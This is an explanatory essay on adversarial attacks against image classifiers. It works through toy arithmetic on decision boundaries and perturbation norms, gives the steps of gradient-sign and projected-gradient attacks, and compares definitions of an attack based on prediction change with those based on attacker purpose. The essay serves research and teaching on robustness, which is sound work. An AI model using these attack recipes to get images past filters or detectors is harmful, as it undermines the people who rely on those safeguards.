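# What counts as a digital image attack, and how it differs from ordinary image editing

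## How changing an image can change a classifier's answer

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed set, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". A digital image attack is commonly described as a change to an image file that makes a trained classifier give a different label. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a change too small to detect by eye can change the label. The common description also fits some ordinary edits, because cropping, brightening, filtering or recompressing a picture sometimes changes its label too. Deciding which changes count as attacks takes a little arithmetic about how a classifier turns a file into a label.

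### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as an array of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for classifiers, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, then outputs the label with the highest score. Many networks also apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and resemble probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change which label the classifier outputs.

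The simplest kind of classifier is linear. For each label, it multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a picture with four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The "dog" weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The "cat" score is −96.8 and the "ship" score is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the bias). The classifier labels the picture "dog" because that label has the highest score.

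### Crossing the boundary

A small change to an image can change its label when the top two scores are close. Suppose another row of four grey pixels has the values 120, 110, 130 and 134. The classifier's cat score is the first pixel plus the third, and its dog score is the second plus the fourth. The cat score is 250 and the dog score is 244, so the label is "cat".

Lowering the first and third pixels by 2 and raising the second and fourth by 2 reduces cat's score to 246 and increases dog's to 248. The label becomes "dog", although no pixel has changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. Raising all four pixels by 2 instead, which brightens the image faintly, gives cat 254 and dog 248, so cat keeps its lead of 6. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the alternating pattern every change reduces cat's lead, while in the brightening the changes cancel out. Of the sixteen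 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 2, only the alternating pattern above changes the label to "dog".

The decision boundary is the set of pictures for which the two highest scores tie, and the margin is the distance from a given picture to the nearest point on that boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that for a linear classifier with two labels, the margin is exactly the lead divided by the length of the difference between the two sets of weights. Here the weights differ by (1, −1, 1, −1), which has length 2, so the margin is 6/2 = 3. The smallest change that reaches the boundary alters each pixel by 1.5, alternating up and down. Since files hold whole numbers, each pixel must change by 2 in this pattern to cross the boundary, because a change of 1 is too small.

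A big lead in score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a big margin. In the Stanford example, "dog" leads "ship" by 377 points and "cat" by 535, yet by the same formula the two boundaries are almost equally far away, at 142 and 149. The "ship" boundary is also unreachable, because the dog weights exceed the ship weights at every pixel, and so does the bias, so "ship" could only win if pixel values went below zero.

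The direction of a change matters much more in real pictures than in a four-pixel example because real pictures have far more pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the effects of many tiny changes add up in a linear classifier, so the total grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes more. Shifting all 150,528 values by 1, each in the direction that most reduces the correct answer's lead, shrinks that lead by 150,528 times the average size of a weight. If the values are shifted up or down at random, most of the effect cancels, and the typical change is around 388 times the weight (the square root of 150,528) when the weights are all of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the worst pattern of shifts on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%.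 Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits with changes of that size.

Modern classifiers are not linear, and it is disputed how well the toy example applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same sum to explain their mistakes. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted that. The network's response was more non-linear along the path from a picture to its adversarial counterpart than in a random direction. The toy example still shows what crossing a boundary means, but it is doubtful that it explains why the boundary lies so close to the picture. For GoogLeNet, a Google network from 2014, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that the average distance to the boundary was about 0.2% of the picture's own length as a vector.

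Besides the classifier's boundary, there is a true boundary between pictures that really show cats and pictures that really show dogs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that in the linear case, adversarial examples exist when a picture lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. A change can then move the picture across the classifier's boundary while it still shows a cat. Any crossing of the classifier's boundary is called a flip, meaning that the classifier's output changes. A flip is not always a mistake, since it may correct an answer that was wrong to begin with.

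### Measuring the size of a change

The perturbation is the changed picture minus the original, pixel by pixel. A norm is a rule for measuring its size, and three are in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value. Researchers often fix a budget, written ε, and allow any perturbation whose norm stays within it. The table applies all three norms to the toy picture and adds two more changes. One alters a single pixel, and the other crops the photograph one pixel further to the right, which removes the first pixel and adds a new one with the value 125 at the end.

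| Change | Pixel values | Cat score | Dog score | Label | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 110, 130, 134 | 250 | 244 | cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four up by 2 | 122, 112, 132, 136 | 254 | 248 | cat | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Alternately down and up by 2 | 118, 112, 128, 136 | 246 | 248 | dog | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Last pixel up by 4 | 120, 110, 130, 138 | 250 | 248 | cat | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Crop moves one pixel right | 110, 130, 134, 125 | 244 | 255 | dog | 4 | 24.4 | 20 |

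The norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. In a full-size colour picture, shifting every value by 2 gives an L2 of about 776 and an L∞ of 2, while turning one black pixel white gives an L2 of 442 and an L∞ of 255. Conventions also vary. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in L0 if any of its three values changes, and they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a step of 2 becomes roughly 0.008. These numbers don't measure how a change looks. Li and colleagues show one photograph beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original.

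### Vision-language models as classifiers

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and writes text in reply. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, note that these free-form replies must be mapped onto a set of labels before they can be compared with a classifier's output. Asking a multiple-choice question largely solves this problem. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, treat the option the model scores highest as its answer, and change only the picture while keeping the question, the options and their order fixed. The model then maps pixel values to one label from a short list, with leads and boundaries like the toy's. The scores can also provide information that the answer alone does not, since Sui and colleagues found cases where the answer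 stayed the same but its support weakened.

When a model classifies an image by answering a multiple-choice question, the classifier is the model together with the question and its options. Kisel and colleagues found that accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options were labels that a classifier easily confuses with the right one than when they were drawn at random. An edit to an image that changes the model's answer under one set of options may therefore well not change it under another.

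### Files, physical objects and training data

A digital image attack changes the image file after the picture exists and before a trained classifier processes it. The attacker can set each of the image's 150,528 values directly. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign changes the object instead, and a camera then records it from varying angles and in varying light. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an attacker in that position can't count on fine control over individual pixels. Changes made to a file can still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures out, and a large fraction still got the wrong label.

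NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data or the model during training, from evasion attacks, which alter the input to a model already in use. In the toy example, poisoning moves the boundary, while editing a file moves the picture. Backdoor attacks do both, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to a picture.

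### What ordinary edits do to the numbers

An ordinary edit changes an image for looks, format or convenience, without regard to any classifier. Cropping deletes rows and columns of pixels and leaves the remaining values unchanged. If a classifier takes a fixed input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, software then enlarges the cropped image, which gives nearly every position in the array a new value. Resizing typically computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old neighbours, which softens fine detail when the picture shrinks. Rotating an image by a quarter turn only moves values to new positions, but rotating it by two degrees to straighten a horizon requires averaging between pixels and leaves empty corners for the software to fill or trim.

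Edits to light and colour keep every pixel in place and change its value according to a rule. Raising the exposure by one stop, equivalent to doubling the light, takes a stored value of 100 to about 138 rather than 200, because image files record brightness on a curve. Values near the top of the range all become 255, and the differences between them are permanently lost. White balance scales red, green and blue by different factors, so a bluish photograph taken in the shade gains red and loses blue. The filters in a phone app usually combine several such rules, sometimes with blur, grain or darkened corners. A black-and-white filter makes the three colour values of each pixel equal.

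JPEG compression usually happens without anyone thinking about it, often when a person sends a photograph through a messaging app. The encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. It then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, generally rounding the fine patterns most heavily. The decoded picture has small errors almost everywhere, and larger ones near sharp edges or at low quality settings.

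Retouching, such as removing a blemish or a lamp post, replaces one patch with values from its surroundings and leaves the rest of the image alone, so the change has a low L0 and possibly a high L∞. Edits by text instruction ("make it look like evening") use a generative model. Many such models regenerate the whole array, so even areas that look untouched can have new values. These edits can also replace the cat with a dog, and the classifier is then correct to answer "dog".

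Researchers have mostly tested what they call corruptions, which overlap with ordinary edits. Sui and colleagues apply 19 types in five families (photometric changes, blur, noise, weather and digital artefacts), each at five strengths. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), another benchmark for vision-language models, addresses a similar range of everyday changes, including low-light noise, rain, fog, compression and blur. Compression and exposure changes are also ordinary edits, but people rarely add fog to improve a photograph, so results on corruptions only partly apply to ordinary editing.

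Two of the changes in the table changed the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". One was a pattern chosen using the classifier's weights, and the other was a crop. In both cases the classifier receives only four numbers, with no record of how they were produced. Surveys of the field use some terms that depend on intent and others that depend only on the effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes an adversarial image as the original plus a perturbation that moves it across the decision boundary. The crop fits that formula, but the survey classes non-malicious corruption separately as "noise". *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) includes intent in its definition of an adversarial example, but its "fooling rate" is the share of perturbed pictures whose label changes,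 whatever the intent. If an ordinary edit and an attack can both change "cat" to "dog", what makes one of them an attack?

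## The view that an attack is a small change that alters the prediction

Research on image attacks against neural networks began with the view that an attack is a very small change to an image that alters the classifier's output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for a picture altered by an "imperceptible non-random perturbation" that changes the network's prediction. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for tiny changes that made the network label them "ostrich". The average change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

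The word "non-random" matters as much as "imperceptible". On handwritten digits, changes found by search, with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel, reduced the targeted classifiers' accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hard for people to read, yet 51% of them still got the right label. Szegedy and colleagues also assumed that a change too small to see doesn't normally alter what a picture shows. On that assumption, if the network was right about the original, a different answer on the altered copy must be wrong.

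Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed a similar method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their main example was a criminal trying to get a malicious PDF past a detector that gives each file a suspicion score. The attacker lowers the score as far as possible while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. That limit represents the attacker's effort or the need to preserve what the file does, not how visible the change is. A spammer, for instance, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. Biggio and colleagues also advised attackers to go well past the decision boundary, because a designer can block an attack that barely crosses it by moving the threshold slightly.

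### Two ways to write the problem

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. For a picture x, a classifier f and a wanted label l, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here r is the perturbation and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 norm. The last condition ensures the result is still a valid image. Many later papers replace f(x + r) = l with f(x + r) ≠ f(x), which allows any label other than the original.

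For a deep network, finding exactly the smallest change that produces the wanted label is generally too hard. Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c‖r‖ plus a loss, where ‖r‖ is the size of the change and c sets how heavily that size is penalised. The loss is high when the network gives the wanted label a low probability. They tried different values of c and kept a small change that produced the label. Its size is only an upper limit on the true minimum, since a better search might find a smaller change.

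The other standard problem fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it, for a budget measured in L∞, in essentially this form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's fixed weights, δ is the perturbation and y is the label of the original picture. The usual loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%, so raising the loss means lowering that probability.

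In the smallest-change problem, the label must change, and researchers measure how much the picture has to be altered. With a fixed limit on the alteration, the label may stay the same, so researchers report the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds. If y is the classifier's prediction for the original picture, the attack succeeds when it changes that prediction. Many researchers use the true label for y instead, which gives a different count when the classifier misclassified the original.

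### Following the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues found an approximate solution to the fixed-budget problem that takes one step, the fast gradient sign method. It relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel value, how quickly the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes the updates during training, produces the whole list in one pass backwards through the network. The method works as follows:

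1. Run the picture through the classifier and compute the loss for its label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 150,528 values.
3. Keep only the sign of each number in the gradient, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture: x + ε · sign(gradient).
5. Bring any value below 0 or above 255 back into range.

In the toy picture, the loss for "cat" rises when the first and third pixels decrease and when the second and fourth increase, so the signs are −1, +1, −1, +1. Multiplying them by the budget of 2 gives the alternating pattern that changed the label to "dog".

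Keeping only the signs of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most. Under an L∞ budget, this loss doesn't weaken an attack on a linear classifier, because every value can move by the full ε regardless of the others. If that classifier has two labels, the single step is the worst possible change. For a deep network, the step is an approximation, because the gradient gives the slope at the original picture and the slope can change along the way. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change GoogLeNet's answer on a photograph with an ε equal to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

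Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step, moving each value by 1 and recomputing the gradient on the new picture each time. After every step they clipped the values so that none differed from the original by more than ε. When ε is 8, a value that starts at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, and a value that starts at 3 has to stay between 0 and 11. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 when ε is 8. To aim for a particular label, they moved in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. They chose the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, because mistaking a dog for an aeroplane is a more interesting error than confusing two breeds of sled dog.

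They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs with Inception v3, a Google network. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy even at a budget of 2. Accuracy then changed little until the budget reached 32, and fell to almost zero at 128, by which point the noise had also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. The repeated methods caused more errors with finer changes that kept the pictures recognisable, although the untargeted version stopped improving at a budget of around 48.

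Mądry and colleagues used the same repeated step, which they called projected gradient descent, often starting from a random point within the budget. They wanted to know whether this search comes close to the worst case, since otherwise a network's score would depend on luck. They restarted the search 100,000 times for each of several pictures from two small image datasets. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method based only on gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated, more damaging changes could exist.

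### Why tiny changes are enough

A gradient search can succeed where random changes of the same size would be harmless, because the effects of random changes on a linear classifier's score mostly cancel instead of adding up. If the classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε × m × n. Moving every input by ε in a random direction typically changes the score by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is ε × m × √n if all the weights have the same absolute value. In that case, the aligned change moves the score √n times as far, or about 388 times for 150,528 inputs.

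Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 500 points, and the two labels' weights differ by 0.01 at every input. Moving 50,000 of the 150,528 values by one step each, in the right directions, cancels the lead. Moving all of them by one step in random directions typically changes the lead by about 4 points. Random noise would have to move every value by about 129 steps to typically change the lead by 500 points, and half the time it would increase the lead.

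The factor of 388 assumes weights of equal size. The factor drops to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve around zero, and to 39 if only one weight in a hundred is nonzero. If the change is measured in L2, the factor is √n whatever the weights are. In an example with 2,500 inputs from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change, and this gap grew with the number of inputs.

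An attacker doesn't need to search every direction to gain most of this advantage. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers searches limited to m randomly chosen directions out of d. For a linear classifier, the smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times as large as with a full search. With only 1% of the directions, it is about 10 times as large, and a change that size may still be too small to notice in a complex picture.

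The square-root argument compares searched changes with random ones. It doesn't show how close the boundary is, which can vary a great deal between classifiers with the same number of inputs. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, altered the first layer of a network that reads house numbers. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median change needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067 in L2 norm. They called the high-dimensional explanation early but influential, and described an emerging consensus that the cause lies in how well training makes a network generalise. Because the number of inputs stayed the same, their experiment supports treating it as only part of the explanation.

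### The case for the definition

Anyone who has the classifier and both files can check whether a picture meets this definition. They run the classifier on both pictures to see whether the labels differ, then subtract one picture from the other and compare the largest difference with ε. Two laboratories that use the same classifier, pictures and budget can compare their results directly.

The definition also makes a strong guarantee possible. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, if the loss stays low for every change within the budget, no allowed change can fool the network. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the networks they trained this way were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. These test results fall short of a guarantee, but they illustrate what one would cover, namely accuracy under changes within the budget. It is hard to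 see how anyone could state a similar guarantee for "all changes made with bad intentions".

Neither formula depends on who made the change or why, so an ordinary recompression that stays within ε and flips the label also counts as an attack. Szegedy and colleagues' word "non-random" might exclude this case, but neither formula includes that condition. This looks like a serious fault in a definition of an attack, though a defender can reply that a guarantee against every change within ε also covers accidental ones.

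If the changes are small enough, a researcher can also reuse the original labels. Changing 50,000 pictures in three ways produces 150,000 new pictures for each budget, and asking people what each one shows would be slow and expensive. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after its pixel values move by 2 steps, so the researcher can count the classifier's errors automatically.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defends small budgets on this ground and calls it a misconception that they are meant to keep changes imperceptible. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on every possible input, but they only know the labels of pictures close to ones that people have labelled. The budget should therefore be as large as possible without changing what any picture shows.

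This also gives Goodfellow a reason to prefer L∞ to L2. In a set of handwritten digits without the 1s, the closest pair from different classes in L2 is a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moves it by 4.8, yet it still looks like a 4. An L2 budget that includes the noisy 4 would also allow a 4 to become a 9. In L∞, the noisy copy is at most 0.3 away, while the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart, so a budget of 0.3 can include the noise without allowing one digit to become another. It is harder to determine whether norms match what people see in photographs.

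Goodfellow nevertheless calls the set-up a toy game. He compares it to the fruit fly in biology, simple and clear enough for basic research, and warns that it doesn't model real security problems. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, also doubt that an attacker needs the smallest possible change, since usually nobody looks at the pictures a classifier processes. These objections weaken the definition as an account of what attackers do, but much less as a way of measuring classifiers, which is the purpose Goodfellow defends.

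### The definition in current use

By 2018 the term had broadened enough that Tanay and colleagues said they were returning to its original meaning. Other researchers still required the prediction to change but relaxed the limit on the size of the alteration. Machado and colleagues, for example, treat invisibility as a feature of an "optimal" adversarial image and put visible changes that fool a classifier in a separate category.

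Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) still use the original formula in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. They define an adversarial example by the smallest perturbation for which f(x) ≠ f(x_adv), where x_adv is the changed picture. Their network rates how clearly a small object shows up in a CT scan of a plastic test block, which helps hospitals choose a radiation dose. A one-step method changed up to 75% of its ratings without visibly altering the scans. Balli and colleagues call the new predictions incorrect, but the formula only requires them to be different, and for the one-step attacks they used the network's own answers as the labels. They were testing a medical tool to improve it, so a definition that ignores motive suited them.

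Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a small change can usually flip the answer of a convolutional network, a type commonly used for pictures. Their theorem covers networks with two possible answers and random weights, as before training. With a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step flips the network's answer, and for typical inputs the step's length is at most a constant times the picture's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. Leaving out the constant, this is 0.26% of the picture's length for 150,528 input values, close to the average of about 0.2% that the DeepFool paper estimated for GoogLeNet. However, the theorem doesn't cover GoogLeNet, which is a trained network.

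The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for a path of many tiny steps. With high probability, the network's output starts within some constant a of zero, and the gradient has length at least C. The gradient also changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the picture, so its length stays at least 2C/3 there. If the output is positive, moving that distance against the gradient lowers it by at least 2a/C × 2C/3, or 4a/3. That is more than a, so the output crosses zero and the answer flips. A more technical argument shows that a single step is enough.

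The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how much their width can grow, and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover the widely used ReLU function. It shows that a very small change to a picture can flip the output of a convolutional network before any training, so bad training data can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show that such flips remain after training. Because an untrained network hasn't learned to tell cats from dogs, "adversarial" in this theorem can only mean that the output changed, not that it became wrong.

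*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy, gives more than one definition of an adversarial example. In the main text, it is an input that is similar to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, and that changes the model's prediction to whatever the attacker chooses. This is stricter than f(x) ≠ f(x_adv), because the attacker must get a particular label, but the taxonomy also covers untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. The glossary uses a broader definition, a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, and doesn't require that the change be small or that the attacker choose the result.

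One of the taxonomy's real-world cases fits the glossary's definition much better than the main one. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients or any other optimisation. Anyone can make these edits in a photo app, and they can easily exceed a small pixel budget. The images differ from ordinary edited pictures because someone made them to get past the detector.

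## The view that an attack is defined by the attacker's purpose

The phishers wanted the detector to fail, and most people would readily call that an attack. Some researchers make this purpose the defining feature of an attack. OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), co-written by Ian Goodfellow, gives the best-known version of this view. It defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

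The wording still varied at the time, even among Goodfellow's own papers. In one paper, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio required both a very slight change to the input and an intention that the classifier get it wrong. Another of their papers, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2017), dropped the size condition and referred to "malicious inputs designed to fool machine learning models". The OpenAI post requires only the intention to cause a mistake, without requiring a small change or malice.

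Cropping the four-pixel picture one pixel further to the right changed the label from "cat" to "dog". If a person made that crop to improve the composition, its purpose means it was not an attack. Suppose instead that someone wants the label "dog" and alternately lowers and raises the pixel values by 1. The cat score falls to 248 and the dog score rises to 246, so the label stays "cat", but the attempt is still an attack because it was meant to change the label. Under the prediction-change definition, both classifications are reversed, provided the budget is large enough to allow the crop.

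### What Goodfellow added in 2018

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow noted that researchers had no agreed definition of "adversarial example". He had coined the term while helping to write Szegedy's paper, and he now preferred the OpenAI wording. He stressed that the attacker doesn't have to start with a clean picture and alter it slightly. His example was a phone photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag. A leading vision model tagged it only as "material". Goodfellow's family weren't sure what it showed either, but they could tell it was fruit and guessed it was an apple.

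Nobody had altered this photograph of a bag, so there is no original image or label to compare it with and no perturbation to measure. Goodfellow counts it as an adversarial example because he deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. Someone who photographed the same bag to show what they had bought could have produced the same pixels without producing an adversarial example. Blurring the picture, an ordinary edit, undid the effect by changing the model's answer to "still life photography", which Goodfellow treats as a success.

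This makes the OpenAI definition broader than digital image attacks, which are changes to a file. Under the purpose view, a digital image attack would be any change to a file, large or small, that someone makes to cause a mistake.

Goodfellow also defined a mistake as a departure from correct behaviour, with human perception as only the best available guide to what is correct. People misread pictures and fall for optical illusions, and he would ideally like classifiers to be harder to fool than people are. The correct answer for the apple was what was in the bag, which the photographer knew, regardless of what his family guessed. By this standard, a picture can be adversarial even if it misleads people as well as the classifier.

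An image edited to fool a classifier counts as an attack even if it fails. Suppose someone edits 200 pictures for this purpose and 30 of them work. Under Goodfellow's definition, all 200 are adversarial examples, and the classifier's error rate on them is 15%. If only the successes counted, every classifier would have an error rate of 100%, so the rate would be useless for comparing them.

### Stating the game

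An intention to cause a mistake is too vague to test a classifier against. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and two colleagues (2018) adopt the OpenAI definition and set out to make it precise. They take it to mean that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever the input itself is like. Research on attacks therefore has to describe the adversary, so they treat each case as a game between an attacker who supplies inputs and a defender whose model labels them.

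The rules cover the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label or a particular one. They also cover what the attacker knows, from every weight in the network to only its outputs for a few queries, and which inputs the attacker may send. The order of play also matters, because if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train the model on them.

Goodfellow's lecture also gives each side a measure of loss, and the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. For example, a face recognition system at a door might mistake an intruder for a random stranger, but the intruder gains only if it mistakes them for someone with access.

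Which of two classifiers is better can depend on how often they are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, between an undefended network and one trained to resist small perturbations. The defended network made fewer errors under attack but more on clean pictures. If all errors count equally, it was the better choice only when attacks made up at least 7.1% of the pictures it received. The actual share depends on people and their motives, so it can't be determined by measuring the classifier alone. This seems a good practical reason to consider the attacker's purpose, however one defines an attack.

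### Five kinds of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five limits on what the attacker may send. The strictest is the indistinguishable perturbation, in which the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.

With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker still works from a given picture but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that looks for copies. The pirate can crop the video, add a wide border or re-film a television screen. Viewers will notice the changes, but they are on the pirate's side and will accept them if they can still enjoy the fight. Someone trying to get compromising pictures of a person past a social media filter works under the same limit, because the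 victim has to remain recognisable.

A non-suspicious input only has to look genuine to a person, and the attacker may make it from scratch. For example, a group of people might be banned from a building where cameras check every face and guards watch for odd behaviour. Any of them may try to get in, wearing any disguise that leaves the face believable and mostly uncovered. The guards don't know what the banned people look like, so it doesn't matter how much the disguise changes the wearer's face.

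A content-constrained input has to carry something, such as an advertisement or a malicious program. Spammers, for instance, put their message in an image attachment designed to evade automatic filters. They create the whole image for this purpose, so it isn't an altered version of another image.

An unconstrained input can be anything. For example, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can put whatever they like in front of the camera, because nobody else is watching.

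Gilmer and colleagues found cases they considered plausible for the last four kinds, although they thought the non-suspicious ones needed some extra assumptions. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, but found no compelling example. An attacker may well prefer a change that nobody notices, because it is easier to deny and may keep working for longer. But if no invisible change works, the attacker can make a visible one or start from another picture. More than fifty papers on defences had nevertheless adopted rules close to the indistinguishable case, with a random starting picture and a small budget for changing it.

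Some of those papers mentioned real threats, and Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a criminal would have good reason to choose the method. One proposal was to alter a cheque subtly so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. The bank would reverse the payment when a teller compared the picture of the cheque with the transaction, so traditional forgery might be more attractive. Another was to alter a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. People can review the photographs, so a driver would do better with a spray sold to make the plate unreadable in them.

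The most common example was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making one takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual system. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs already get knocked over or blown down, and cars have to cope with that. The same argument about effort applies to image files. Somebody who wants to get a picture past a filter has little reason to compute a gradient if cropping the picture works.

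The fallen sign also shows that purpose is not enough by itself. If the camera's picture contains no visible stop sign, "no stop sign" is arguably the right label. The saboteur has then succeeded without the classifier making a mistake, so this isn't an adversarial example by the OpenAI definition. Gilmer and colleagues accept this, and they suggest that adversarial examples may miss something important about a system's security when an attacker can reach the goal more easily without a labelling error.

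They found no case for indistinguishable changes, but that was in 2018, and they describe their scenarios as sketches. The finding is good evidence that a definition of attack shouldn't require invisibility, but much weaker evidence against studying small changes. They accept that researchers can have other reasons to study them.

They also tested whether a defence built for one set of rules holds up under another. They used the digit-reading network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The new attacker could change the background by any amount but could not alter any pixel within two steps of a pen stroke. The digits remained readable, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the digit at a random angle often worked too, taking a median of six tries and requiring no knowledge of the network. The network's high accuracy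 within the 0.3 limit therefore did not show how accurate it would be against an attacker who only needs to keep the digit legible.

### Can purpose carry the definition?

Examining a misclassified picture doesn't reliably show whether someone intended the error. A researcher can therefore calculate what share of the labels changed, but can't tell from the images alone how many of those changes were deliberate.

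Supporters of the purpose view can reply that a definition of an attack doesn't have to provide a way to detect one. Investigators can infer purpose from the circumstances, such as an account uploading forty versions of one picture in an hour. In an experiment, the researcher specifies what result the attacker wants and which inputs the attacker may send, then measures how well the classifier performs. This reply works well for laboratory tests and for services that keep records. It doesn't help with a single picture from an unknown sender, which may be an attack even if nobody can establish that it is.

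The same file can also be an attack on one occasion and not on another. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary pictures in the hope that the classifier gets one wrong. At an error rate of 5%, this takes 20 pictures on average. Any defence that makes a network less accurate on clean pictures makes this attack easier. Goodfellow points out that once attackers have found a mistake, they can send the same picture every time. If an honest user's photograph slips past a filter by accident, and somebody else notices and sends the same file again on purpose, only the second upload is an attack.

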